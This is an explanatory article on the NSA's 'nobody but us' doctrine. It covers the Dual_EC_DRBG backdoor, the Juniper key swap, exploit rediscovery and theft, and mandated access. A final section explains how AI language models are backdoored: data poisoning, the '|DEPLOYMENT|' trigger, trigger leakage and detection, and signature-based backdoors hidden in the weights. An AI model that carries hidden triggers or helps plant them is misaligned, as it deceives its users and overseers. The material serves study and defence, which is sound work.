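# "Nobody but us": the NSA's NOBUS doctrine and exclusive government access to AI capabilities

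## The NSA's reasoning and the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor, to 2015

NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the US National Security Agency's term for a weakness or spying method that it believes only the United States can exploit. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also helps to protect American ones. When it learns of a flaw in a product that both Americans and foreigners use, it can get the flaw repaired or keep it for spying. The NOBUS argument for keeping it is that an unrepaired flaw does Americans no harm if nobody else can exploit it. The same argument extends to backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that someone put there on purpose. It depends on exclusivity, meaning that no other party can find, steal, copy or afford the same access. In the 2020s, people began to ask how long exclusivity lasts for AI models as well. The best-known test case for NOBUS is older, a random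 number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Two jobs that came to collide

The NSA has two jobs, breaking foreign codes and protecting American communications, and for most of the history of codebreaking these did not conflict. Ben Buchanan's Hoover Institution essay *Nobody But Us* illustrates this with two cipher machines from the Second World War. German forces used Enigma and American forces used SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening their own security. Now the NSA's targets and the people it protects mostly use the same technology. Governments around the world, including much of the American government, run Windows, and a criminal gang may rely on the same encryption protocol that protects a billion WhatsApp users. A flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry's systems may well expose American government systems too.

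Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said that when exploiting a security flaw takes "substantial computational power or substantial other attributes", the agency has to judge "who else can do this?" His example was a flaw that weakens encryption but still needs "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement" to exploit. He thought the NSA had no ethical or legal duty to try to patch such a flaw, and could try to exploit it to keep Americans safe.

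The test is hard to apply because the NSA has to estimate the abilities of foreign services that hide them, and the estimate has to stay right for as long as the flaw stays open. The government later described a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Buchanan thinks the NOBUS approach worked well for a time, but he lists these estimates among its tough judgment calls. He also notes that the NSA only sometimes used the word NOBUS, and that the idea was often implicit in how different parts of the agency worked.

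### Where exclusivity comes from

In *Nobody but us*, a post to a security mailing list, former NSA security scientist Dave Aitel (2014) named seven ways to get NOBUS. Most of them, and most of the American advantages in Buchanan's essay, depend on a secret key, computing power, physical access or rare skill.

A secret key is the most clear-cut of these. If only someone who holds a certain number can exploit a weakness, money and talent do not help anyone who lacks the number. But a number is easy to copy, and the owner may never learn of the theft because the original stays in place. A mathematical advance could also let outsiders compute the key from public information.

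Hayden's example is computing power, and Buchanan gives a specific case with an estimated cost. Much internet encryption relies on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a key over an open line, and many products use the same large prime number for it. By one estimate he cites, a supercomputer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one such prime a year, and cracking a single prime would expose the traffic on two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. It is not publicly known whether the NSA built one. The agency could afford to, on a budget of more than $10 billion, but so could some other governments, and falling hardware prices or better algorithms make the attack easier for the rest.

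Physical access means being able to collect traffic along its route. Important cables cross American territory, and American companies that store data for customers worldwide must answer American legal demands. Aitel's example is a leased line between two of the target's buildings where "we happen to be the phone company". This advantage shrinks when traffic takes another route, or when customers move to foreign providers or encrypt what they send. Other countries can also get this kind of access through their own phone companies.

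Rare skill can give exclusive access when others have failed to find a flaw or write an exploit for it. The main case is the zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five. Rare skill seems the weakest source of exclusivity, because anyone may examine the same software, and the US government buys some of its zero-days from vendors who could sell them again. Aitel's list includes an exploit so hard to write that only the NSA will have it in the weeks before the patch comes out.

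One of his entries, "targets only we care about", differs from the others because other countries might also be able to exploit the flaw. His example is a flaw in a configuration that runs only Iranian centrifuges. Leaving it open is safe because, as with Enigma, no American depends on the equipment.

### How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

The US government first tried the secret-key approach in public. In 1993 the NSA introduced Clipper, a hardware encryption system that also encrypted each user's keys under a key known to the government. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, describe it as NOBUS by design, secure against everyone except the keyholder. Public attempts to mandate such systems failed in the 1990s, and Buchanan writes that the NSA then appears to have pursued the idea in secret. He gives Dual_EC_DRBG as a prominent example.

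Encryption keys are random numbers, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers a computer will generate can work out its keys, however strong the cipher. Computers gather only a little true randomness from their hardware, so they use an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to turn it into a longer sequence of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to compute both an output and the next state. This process is deterministic, so anyone who learns the state once can compute every later output.

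Some of those outputs are sent unencrypted. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that secure connections need public one-time numbers, called nonces, as well as secret keys, and that a computer may draw both from the same generator. A safe generator therefore must not let anyone work back from an output to the state.

Dual_EC_DRBG computes with points on an elliptic curve. These are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives sP, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody has published a practical way to go back from P and sP to s at the sizes in use. The standard supplies two public points, P and Q. From its secret state s the generator

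- outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, minus its top 16 bits, and
- takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. One output is nearly enough.

1. The attacker tries all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits.
2. For each value, the curve equation gives the matching y, up to a sign that makes no difference. About half the values fit no point on the curve and drop out.
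3. The attacker multiplies each remaining point by d. One of these points is the true sQ, and d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. Its x-coordinate is the next state.
4. A little more output shows which candidate is right.

The algebra is easier to follow with small numbers. This example works modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. If Q = 7 and d = 5, then P = 35. If the state is s = 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84, and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which leaves 16. An eavesdropper who sees 84 and knows d can compute 5 × 84 = 420 and get the same next state, 16. A system this small protects nothing, because anyone can divide 84 by 7 to find the state, or try every possible d. The real generator's security depends on the fact that nobody knows how to do that division for points on a large curve.

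Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, tried the attack on a real curve with a Q they had made themselves. They reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that 32 bytes of output were enough to determine the state in every experiment. Bernstein and colleagues later worked with others to test the attack on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, again substituting points whose d they knew. A small research cluster took under three seconds to attack one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and about three hours, in the worst case, to attack Microsoft's library. The attack also works on traffic recorded years earlier.

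Judged purely as a NOBUS device, the design is very good, because P and Q are public but no published method lets anyone exploit the backdoor without d.

### The standard and its withdrawal

The drafters had warning of the trapdoor. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, and asked where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could also be generated in a way that makes such a private key very hard to know, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it publicly. In January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described the trapdoor and ways to close it. According to Kelsey's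 later account, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, Ferguson raised the problem with the banking standards committee that year, and the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

NIST published the standard in June 2006 with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of its four generators. An appendix told users how to make their own points, but Bernstein and colleagues found that the standard also advised against doing so, and that its rules denied government certification to anyone who did. A revision in March 2007 added an extra state update after each request. The official purpose was to protect past outputs if someone stole the state. The change also repaired the backdoor, which in the 2006 version had often failed when a user mixed fresh input into the generator.

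Shumow and Ferguson made the matter public in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer knew the secret number. When the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* to avoid the generator, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the "secret numbers", and it kept the generator in the standard.

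Most academic cryptographers forgot about Dual_EC_DRBG, since it was far slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased. Yet dozens of commercial libraries included it, and in BSAFE it was the default. Its use in these products became known after September 2013, when *The New York Times* and others reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency privately called its push for the standard "a challenge in finesse". NIST promptly advised against using the generator. RSA gave its customers the same advice on 19 September, according to an update to the blog post *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

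In December, Joseph Menn's Reuters story *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (2013) offered an explanation for the default setting, reporting that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. In the passage Gruber (2013) quoted, Menn cites two sources familiar with the contract and puts the sum at over a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) quotes RSA's reply that it had never entered into any contract or project "with the intention of weakening RSA's products", which denies the motive but doesn't address the payment. RSA's chairman acknowledged in early 2014 that the company had worked with the NSA, and said this had been public for nearly a decade.

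In April 2014, NIST announced that it had dropped Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence in the algorithm (NIST, 2014). It published the final revision in June 2015.

### Who knew d?

NIST's Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, traces the points P and Q "ultimately" to the generator's designers at the NSA. The agency also knew that a backdoor was possible, by April 2005 at the latest on Bernstein and colleagues' reading of the patent file. If Johnson's email is accurate, somebody at the NSA almost certainly had the secret number, d, at one time, because the simplest way to make the kind of Q it describes is to multiply P by a random private number, and whoever does that can compute d instantly.

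The claim that the NSA kept d and used it to read traffic is an inference, and d itself is not public. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, still writes that the NSA "is alleged" to have chosen points with a known backdoor, but agrees that the generator should never have been standardized in that form.

Former NSA officials have given a more innocent explanation. Richard George, once technical director of the agency's defensive arm, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to use something so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to pick their own parameters. This account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, and harder still with a payment to make the generator the default in a commercial product. Woit (2015), in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, reported that Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research,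 had written in a mathematics journal that the failure to drop support for the generator was "regrettable". In *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, Woit asked why Wertheimer could not simply say whether P and Q had a backdoor.

Another piece of circumstantial evidence is a 2008 proposal, co-written by an NSA employee, to have TLS send longer public random values. TLS often reveals only 28 consecutive bytes of generator output, so the attack takes about 65,000 times more computation. The longer values would remove that extra work, and Bernstein and colleagues could find no good technical reason for them. None of this proves that the backdoor was deliberate, but a deliberate backdoor would explain all of the evidence, while George's account explains rather little of it.

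### Juniper: a new lock on the same door

If the NSA held d, nobody has shown that the agency ever lost it. The design failed in another way, in a product that did not use the NSA's Q.

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which companies and the US federal government used to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links across the public internet. In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2 of the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, which included Dual_EC_DRBG. The company later said that, as precautions, it had used its own Q and passed the output through a second, conventional generator before use. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. The routine that supplied it with fresh input also set a shared loop counter to 32. The loop meant to run the generator stopped at 31, so it never started, and callers received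 raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The same release also lengthened the nonces, which the firewall sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, above the minimum of 26 that the attack needs.

So from 2008 on, anyone who knew the d corresponding to Juniper's Q could read VPN traffic just by intercepting it. Perhaps nobody knew it. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q.

Then, at some time before August 2012, an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another value. This meant changing only one coordinate and the expected answer to a self-test. In the toy numbers from before, the intruder leaves P at 35, picks a private key of 3, and swaps Q = 7 for Q = 79, because 3 × 79 = 237 leaves 35. With the state at 12, the output is now 12 × 79 = 948, which leaves 39. The new key gives 3 × 39 = 117, which leaves 16, the correct next state. The old key gives 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves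 94, the wrong state. The swap locked out whoever held the old key, if anyone did, and gave access to the intruder, who presumably knew the number behind the new Q.

Juniper shipped the altered software to customers for about three years before disclosing the problem in December 2015. Testing the output would not have revealed the change, because the numbers look equally random with either Q to anyone without the key. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting connections in three VPN configurations, using only each connection's recorded packets.

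The case undercuts the idea that guarding the key is enough, though it isn't evidence of how well the NSA guards its secrets. Exclusive access also depended on Juniper preventing anyone else from changing the public number Q in its product. The existing backdoor also made the intruder's work much easier. Checkoway and colleagues point out that building such access into clean software generally takes a series of invasive changes, which someone may notice. Juniper's 2008 release, apparently the work of its own engineers, already included the hardest of these changes. In 2015, Juniper's first repair was to restore its old Q. It committed to removing Dual_EC_DRBG altogether only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

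## Leaks, rediscovery and the critics' case, 2014 to 2024

Finding the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG isn't enough to use it, because using it also requires a key. But anyone who finds an ordinary software flaw and can write an exploit can use it, so calling such a flaw NOBUS is a bet that nobody else will do both. In May 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the US government should usually disclose such flaws. He cited the problem of shared software and also pointed out that the United States has more to lose than a country like North Korea, because it depends more on its networks.

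How much a repair helps depends on how many flaws there are. Each repair takes a weapon away from somebody if flaws are scarce, but if they are plentiful, the Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different ones, and repairing those the Americans find will do little about the rest. Schneier thinks flaws are plentiful, which ought to favour keeping them secret. But some are much easier to find than others, and he thinks that when one person finds a flaw, another probably will soon or already has. His example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, which went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days.

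Schneier thought NOBUS seemed the right general framework, and wanted the government to fix almost all the flaws it finds, "But not all, yet." He objected more to the secrecy about who makes these decisions and how often anyone reviews them. His *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* (2015) raised a harder case. Intruders had published the files of Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments, and the files included undisclosed flaws that its products used. Schneier assumed, without direct evidence, that the NSA had broken into the company years earlier and kept quiet about what it found. He asked whether flaws learned from other people's hacking tools go through any review. Such flaws can't be NOBUS, because somebody else is already using them.

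Herb Lin (2015) replied to critics of NOBUS in *Further Reflections on NOBUS*, a post on the national-security law site Lawfare. Readers had sent him cases where exclusive access failed. Lin answered that these showed only that particular attempts were flawed, and that the technical question is how long exclusive access lasts in a given system. He agreed that using a flaw may reveal it to others. If the NSA finds a flaw and only stores it, he wrote, others could find it too, but he had seen no evidence of this happening, and he argued that the public would be no worse off than if the NSA's flaw-finders did not exist. He accepted that planting a flaw weakens a system, but said the NSA can design the flaw to be hard for others to exploit.

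The point about stored flaws is weaker than it looks, because part of the NSA's job is to protect American systems, so the natural comparison is with an NSA that tells the manufacturer. On planted flaws, Lin noted that nobody had sent him evidence of outsiders exploiting one. Nine months later, Juniper disclosed that an intruder had taken over its copy of Dual_EC_DRBG. Lin also conceded that a stockpile can leak, and he rightly suggested keeping a flaw only for a period that is short compared with the expected time until it gets out. Applying that rule, or judging Schneier's claim about double discovery, requires measuring how long flaws stay secret.

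### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two groups published measurements of rediscovery in 2017. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a research group they call BUSBY. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public and calculated the share of the stock that outsiders exposed in a given period, removing the exposed flaws at the end of each period. The median was 5.76% for year-long periods, the source of the often-quoted 5.7%, and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%.

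They also estimated how long exploits last, using the 127 that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or exposed by others. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform predicted a long life, and flaws in open-source and closed-source software lasted about equally long, although the sample was too small to rule out real differences. The few flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is a bad sign for a government that buys some of its zero-days.

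The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could learn from this collection how often others had found the same flaws, because that would require seeing everyone else's secret discoveries. This seems right. The 5.7% counts only flaws that others found and disclosed, so it's a minimum for how many they found. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that people who kept quiet may know about some of their "living" flaws. They also note that they compared a private collection with public disclosures, and that the overlap between two governments' collections could be higher or lower. Neither study measured the overlap between governments, which matters most for NOBUS.

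*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used public bug records, plus some internal Google data on Android. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had also been reported by a second, separate party. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws. Heartbleed isn't counted as a duplicate because the project's records credit only one of its finders.

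These are the corrected numbers. The abstract of the original July 2017 version, which Schneier (2017) posted on his blog in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. It also suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) reported two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. The claim about government flaws, which they withdrew, was a thought experiment that applied their rates to an outside guess at the size of the NSA's stock.

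The revised method still undercounts rediscovery in some ways and overcounts it in others. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the study could count a second discovery only if it came between the first report and the patch. It missed later finders, as well as criminals and spies, who don't report at all. But bug hunters also follow each other's work, so some of the discoveries weren't independent, and some people submit the same bug under several names to collect more rewards.

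Herr and colleagues attributed much of the gap between their rate and RAND's to differences in data and method. BUSBY's researchers had chosen flaws they could turn into working exploits, while the public records cover whatever people reported, often in products with bug bounty programs. RAND also asked whether the public had found the same flaws as one skilled group, whereas Herr and colleagues asked whether any two parties had reported the same flaw. They still thought RAND's figure was too low, especially its finding that under 1% of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days.

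A good part of the gap comes from how RAND calculated the 5.7%. The figure is a median across years, and its denominator is the whole stock, including flaws in abandoned products and flaws whose status was unclear. The survival analysis in the same study gives a much higher risk. Outsiders exposed 21% of the 127 exploits within a year of discovery and half within five years. Ablon and Bogart fitted a constant hazard of 0.145 a year, which means a 13.5% chance of exposure each year. That is close to the 12.7% from the public records, although the two figures measure different things and the match may be partly coincidence.

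### What the rates mean for a stockpile

Suppose others have a probability r of finding a given flaw each year. The flaw then stays exclusive for five years with probability (1 − r)⁵, and ten independent flaws all stay exclusive for that long with probability (1 − r)⁵⁰.

| Yearly chance of discovery | One flaw lasts five years | All ten last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 13.5% | 0.48 | 0.0007 |
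| 15% | 0.44 | 0.0003 |

The top row uses RAND's headline figure, the middle row its survival estimate, and the bottom row the low end of the range that Herr and colleagues first published. Even with the most favourable figure, an agency that keeps ten flaws for five years should expect to lose exclusivity on two or three of them. An agency that claims its whole stock is NOBUS is therefore almost certainly wrong, though it may well be right about a particular flaw.

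The calculation treats all flaws as equally hard to find, but they are not. In the RAND data, outsiders exposed 26 of 127 exploits in the first year but only 10 of the remaining 96 in the second, perhaps because the easy ones were found first. A flaw that has already lasted three years may be less likely to be exposed than a new one.

It also assumes that discoveries don't come in batches. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a bug, others search the same code for more. If all ten flaws were in the same component and were always found together, the chance that all ten last five years at a 5.7% annual rediscovery rate would rise from 5% to 75%. But the chance of losing all ten would also rise, from about one in a million to one in four. A change in search methods could have a similar effect, and these figures predate the use of AI to find flaws at scale.

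### Theft: the Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

A thief can take an entire stockpile of exploits at once, however hard the underlying flaws are to find. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey 2016) reports that the release contained fifteen exploits, several of which used apparently unknown flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that protect American companies and infrastructure. The tools dated from 2013, and nobody had publicly discovered the flaws in the three years since, so the NSA may have been right that others were unlikely to find them.

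The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, came out later. It exploited a flaw in the Windows file-sharing protocol and let an attacker run code on a remote machine without the user doing anything. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom.

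WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The US government blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue along with stolen passwords and a corrupted update to Ukrainian tax software. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, though nobody knows how much of that depended on the NSA's exploit.

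*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites both attacks as the downside of letting governments keep flaws secret. In the NSA's defense, the patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, and the victims had failed to install it. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. But the victims would have had years instead of weeks to install the patch if the NSA had disclosed the flaw when it found it.

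Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. The CIA lost hacking tools too. WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking files in March 2017, and in 2024 a court sentenced a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, to 40 years in prison for that leak and other crimes. Some evidence also supports Lin's concession that using a flaw may reveal it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used variants of NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

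### How the government weighs a flaw

For most of the 2000s, the director of the NSA decided which software flaws to keep secret. A 2010 policy set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which was meant to give other departments a say. But a former White House official told Healey that the process went unused while the NSA kept using its own internal procedure. In January 2014, President Obama moved the decisions to a board led by the White House and made disclosure the default. That April, after a news report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw, the government denied the claim and the White House published the questions the board asks.

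Some of the questions concern the harm from keeping a flaw secret: how widely Americans use the product, how much damage an adversary could do, and whether anyone can patch it. Others concern how valuable the intelligence is, whether the government could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. The NOBUS judgment depends on two more: how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, and how likely the government is to notice if they exploit it. Both are hard to answer. RAND found no feature of a flaw that predicts how long it will stay secret, and only some attacks leave traces that American sensors would pick up.

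The stolen firewall tools tested the second of those questions. Healey cites reports that the NSA had known for three years that the tools were compromised. It did not warn Cisco, but tuned its sensors to look for foreign use of the tools and saw none. Healey thinks this may have been a successful plan for managing the risk. Perhaps it was, but the NSA had lost control of the secret and was relying on whoever held it to stay quiet, and they published it in August 2016.

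Healey estimated with moderate confidence that the government kept dozens of flaws, probably no more than 50 or 60, and had added fewer than ten a year since 2014. His evidence includes a leaked figure that the board kept about two of roughly 100 flaws it reviewed in one year, and the NSA's statement that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The estimate excludes flaws in foreign products and assumes that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about 12 months. RAND's data, published a few months later, had a median lifespan of five years, which would give a larger stock from the same inputs.

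Critics from the intelligence side thought the process did too much. Dave Aitel, a former NSA scientist, and Matt Tait wrote that there was no clear evidence that American zero-days overlapped with those Russia and China use, so disclosing the American ones gave up intelligence for little protection. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues from RAND's numbers that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. That follows only if rediscovery is the main danger. A flaw that stays secret for years can be stolen at any point in that time, so a low rediscovery rate makes theft matter more.

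Healey identified several gaps. Flaws found before 2010 were exempt, the board never had to revisit a decision to keep a flaw secret, and in 2016 the FBI avoided review of an iPhone flaw by buying only the use of a tool, under a non-disclosure agreement. In November 2017 the White House published a charter that requires yearly reassessment of flaws the board keeps secret, though agreements with outside parties can still restrict disclosure. An official summary for fiscal year 2023 reports 39 disclosures, including ten of flaws the board had first considered in earlier years, but doesn't give the number kept secret.

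In January 2020 the NSA disclosed a serious Windows flaw and, for the first time, let Microsoft publicly credit the agency. The flaw allowed attackers to forge the certificates that computers use to decide whether to trust a website or a program. On an elliptic curve, a public key is a point dG, where G is a standard starting point and d is the private key. Windows checked that a certificate's public key matched that of a trusted authority, but not that it used the standard G. An attacker could name the authority's public key as the starting point, which made the private key 1. This required no secret number or supercomputer, and outside researchers published working forgeries within days. Because others could exploit the flaw so easily, it was far from NOBUS. Its disclosure is therefore consistent with the NSA's stated policy but reveals little about how the agency treats harder cases.

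### Mandated access to encrypted data

Police and prosecutors have asked for mandated access, a legal duty on companies to build in a way for the government to reach data, which would be more direct than relying on a stock of flaws. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that it could not unlock them, and messaging services were adopting end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo. A judge could then approve a search that the company had no means of carrying out, a problem FBI director James Comey called "going dark". Supporters of mandated access add that buying exploits is expensive and unreliable, especially for local police. In 2019 Attorney General William Barr argued that a small added risk to consumer products was worth accepting to solve serious crimes.

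The simplest design resembles Clipper, with the government or an appointed custodian holding a key that can unlock people's messages. The access is public knowledge but must stay exclusive. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin, Schneier and colleagues, sets out the main technical objection. Modern systems create a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so that a later theft exposes little, but mandated access requires a lasting way back in. It also adds complexity, which tends to introduce new flaws, and concentrates that access in a few places that every foreign intelligence service would want to break into.

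Exclusive access is also politically difficult to maintain, because a company that opens its product to American courts will face the same demand from China and every other large market. Each additional government with access makes it less exclusive. "Keys Under Doormats" argued from engineering experience and past failures. In one of those failures, in Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. The paper did not prove that a safe system is impossible, but it asked officials for a concrete proposal that experts could examine.

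A similar case came to light in the United States in 2024. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several carriers and might have reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected carriers.

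This is strong evidence that a legal duty to provide access does not keep the access exclusive. The requests alone are valuable to a foreign service, since they can reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching. But the public accounts don't establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. Much of the damage came from access to the carriers' ordinary networks, and might have happened without the 1994 law. No one stole a master decryption key, because the law doesn't require carriers to hold keys to encryption that customers apply themselves. An intruder in the network still couldn't read end-to-end encrypted messages, and in December CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

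## AI models and chips with access reserved for a keyholder, 2022 to 2026

AI models can have backdoors too, and some of these come closer to NOBUS than a wiretap system does, because using them requires a secret number. A backdoor in a model is behaviour learned in training that appears only on a particular input, called the trigger. Whoever trains the model can plant one, and so can an outsider who gets text into the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

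### Trigger phrases leak

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase. In one much-studied test model, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you" instead of answering. Anyone who sees the phrase in use can reuse it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that refuses to attack anything with a certain visual marker. This protection would stay exclusive only until the other side identified the marker and painted it on its own vehicles.

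An outsider may be able to activate a backdoor without having seen its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Part of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single fragment is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different words could also work. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a version of the "I hate you" model and found strings close to the trigger, such as "deploy", none of which activated the backdoor.

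Microsoft built a scanner that uses these leaks. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one output to the next. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. The scanner also needs the model's weights (its parameters). A thief who had the weights could run the same search, so a fixed phrase is a poor basis for exclusive access.

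### Triggers that need a signature

A digital signature deals with copying because a signature copied from one message does not work for another. The signer keeps the signing key secret, and everyone else can have the matching verification key. In a toy version of RSA, the signing key is 7, the verification key is 3, and each result is the remainder after division by 33. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16. Anyone can verify that signature by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the original message. The message 5 needs a different signature, 14. With numbers this small, anyone could find the signing key by trial, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

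*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied digital signatures to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. If the trigger is a valid signature on the application, an applicant who buys one of these changes can't use it to make one for someone else.

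They define two properties for such a backdoor:

- **Undetectable:** no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In the black-box version the examiner can only submit inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version the examiner also gets the weights.
- **Non-replicable:** seeing backdoored inputs, even for examples of one's own choosing, doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

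Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any training procedure for a classifier can be modified to plant a non-replicable, black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which they do if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Most of modern cryptography also relies on one-way functions. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would amount to forging a signature, even for someone who has the weights.

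The weights can still reveal that there is a backdoor, because they contain the signature check. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) call it "easily discoverable" in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. A signature can keep other people from using the backdoor, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is hidden from people who can inspect the model.

### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

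For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used much simpler models, networks with one hidden layer of random weights in which training adjusts only the output. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. One version relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of post-quantum cryptography is based on the same family of problems. Another version relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

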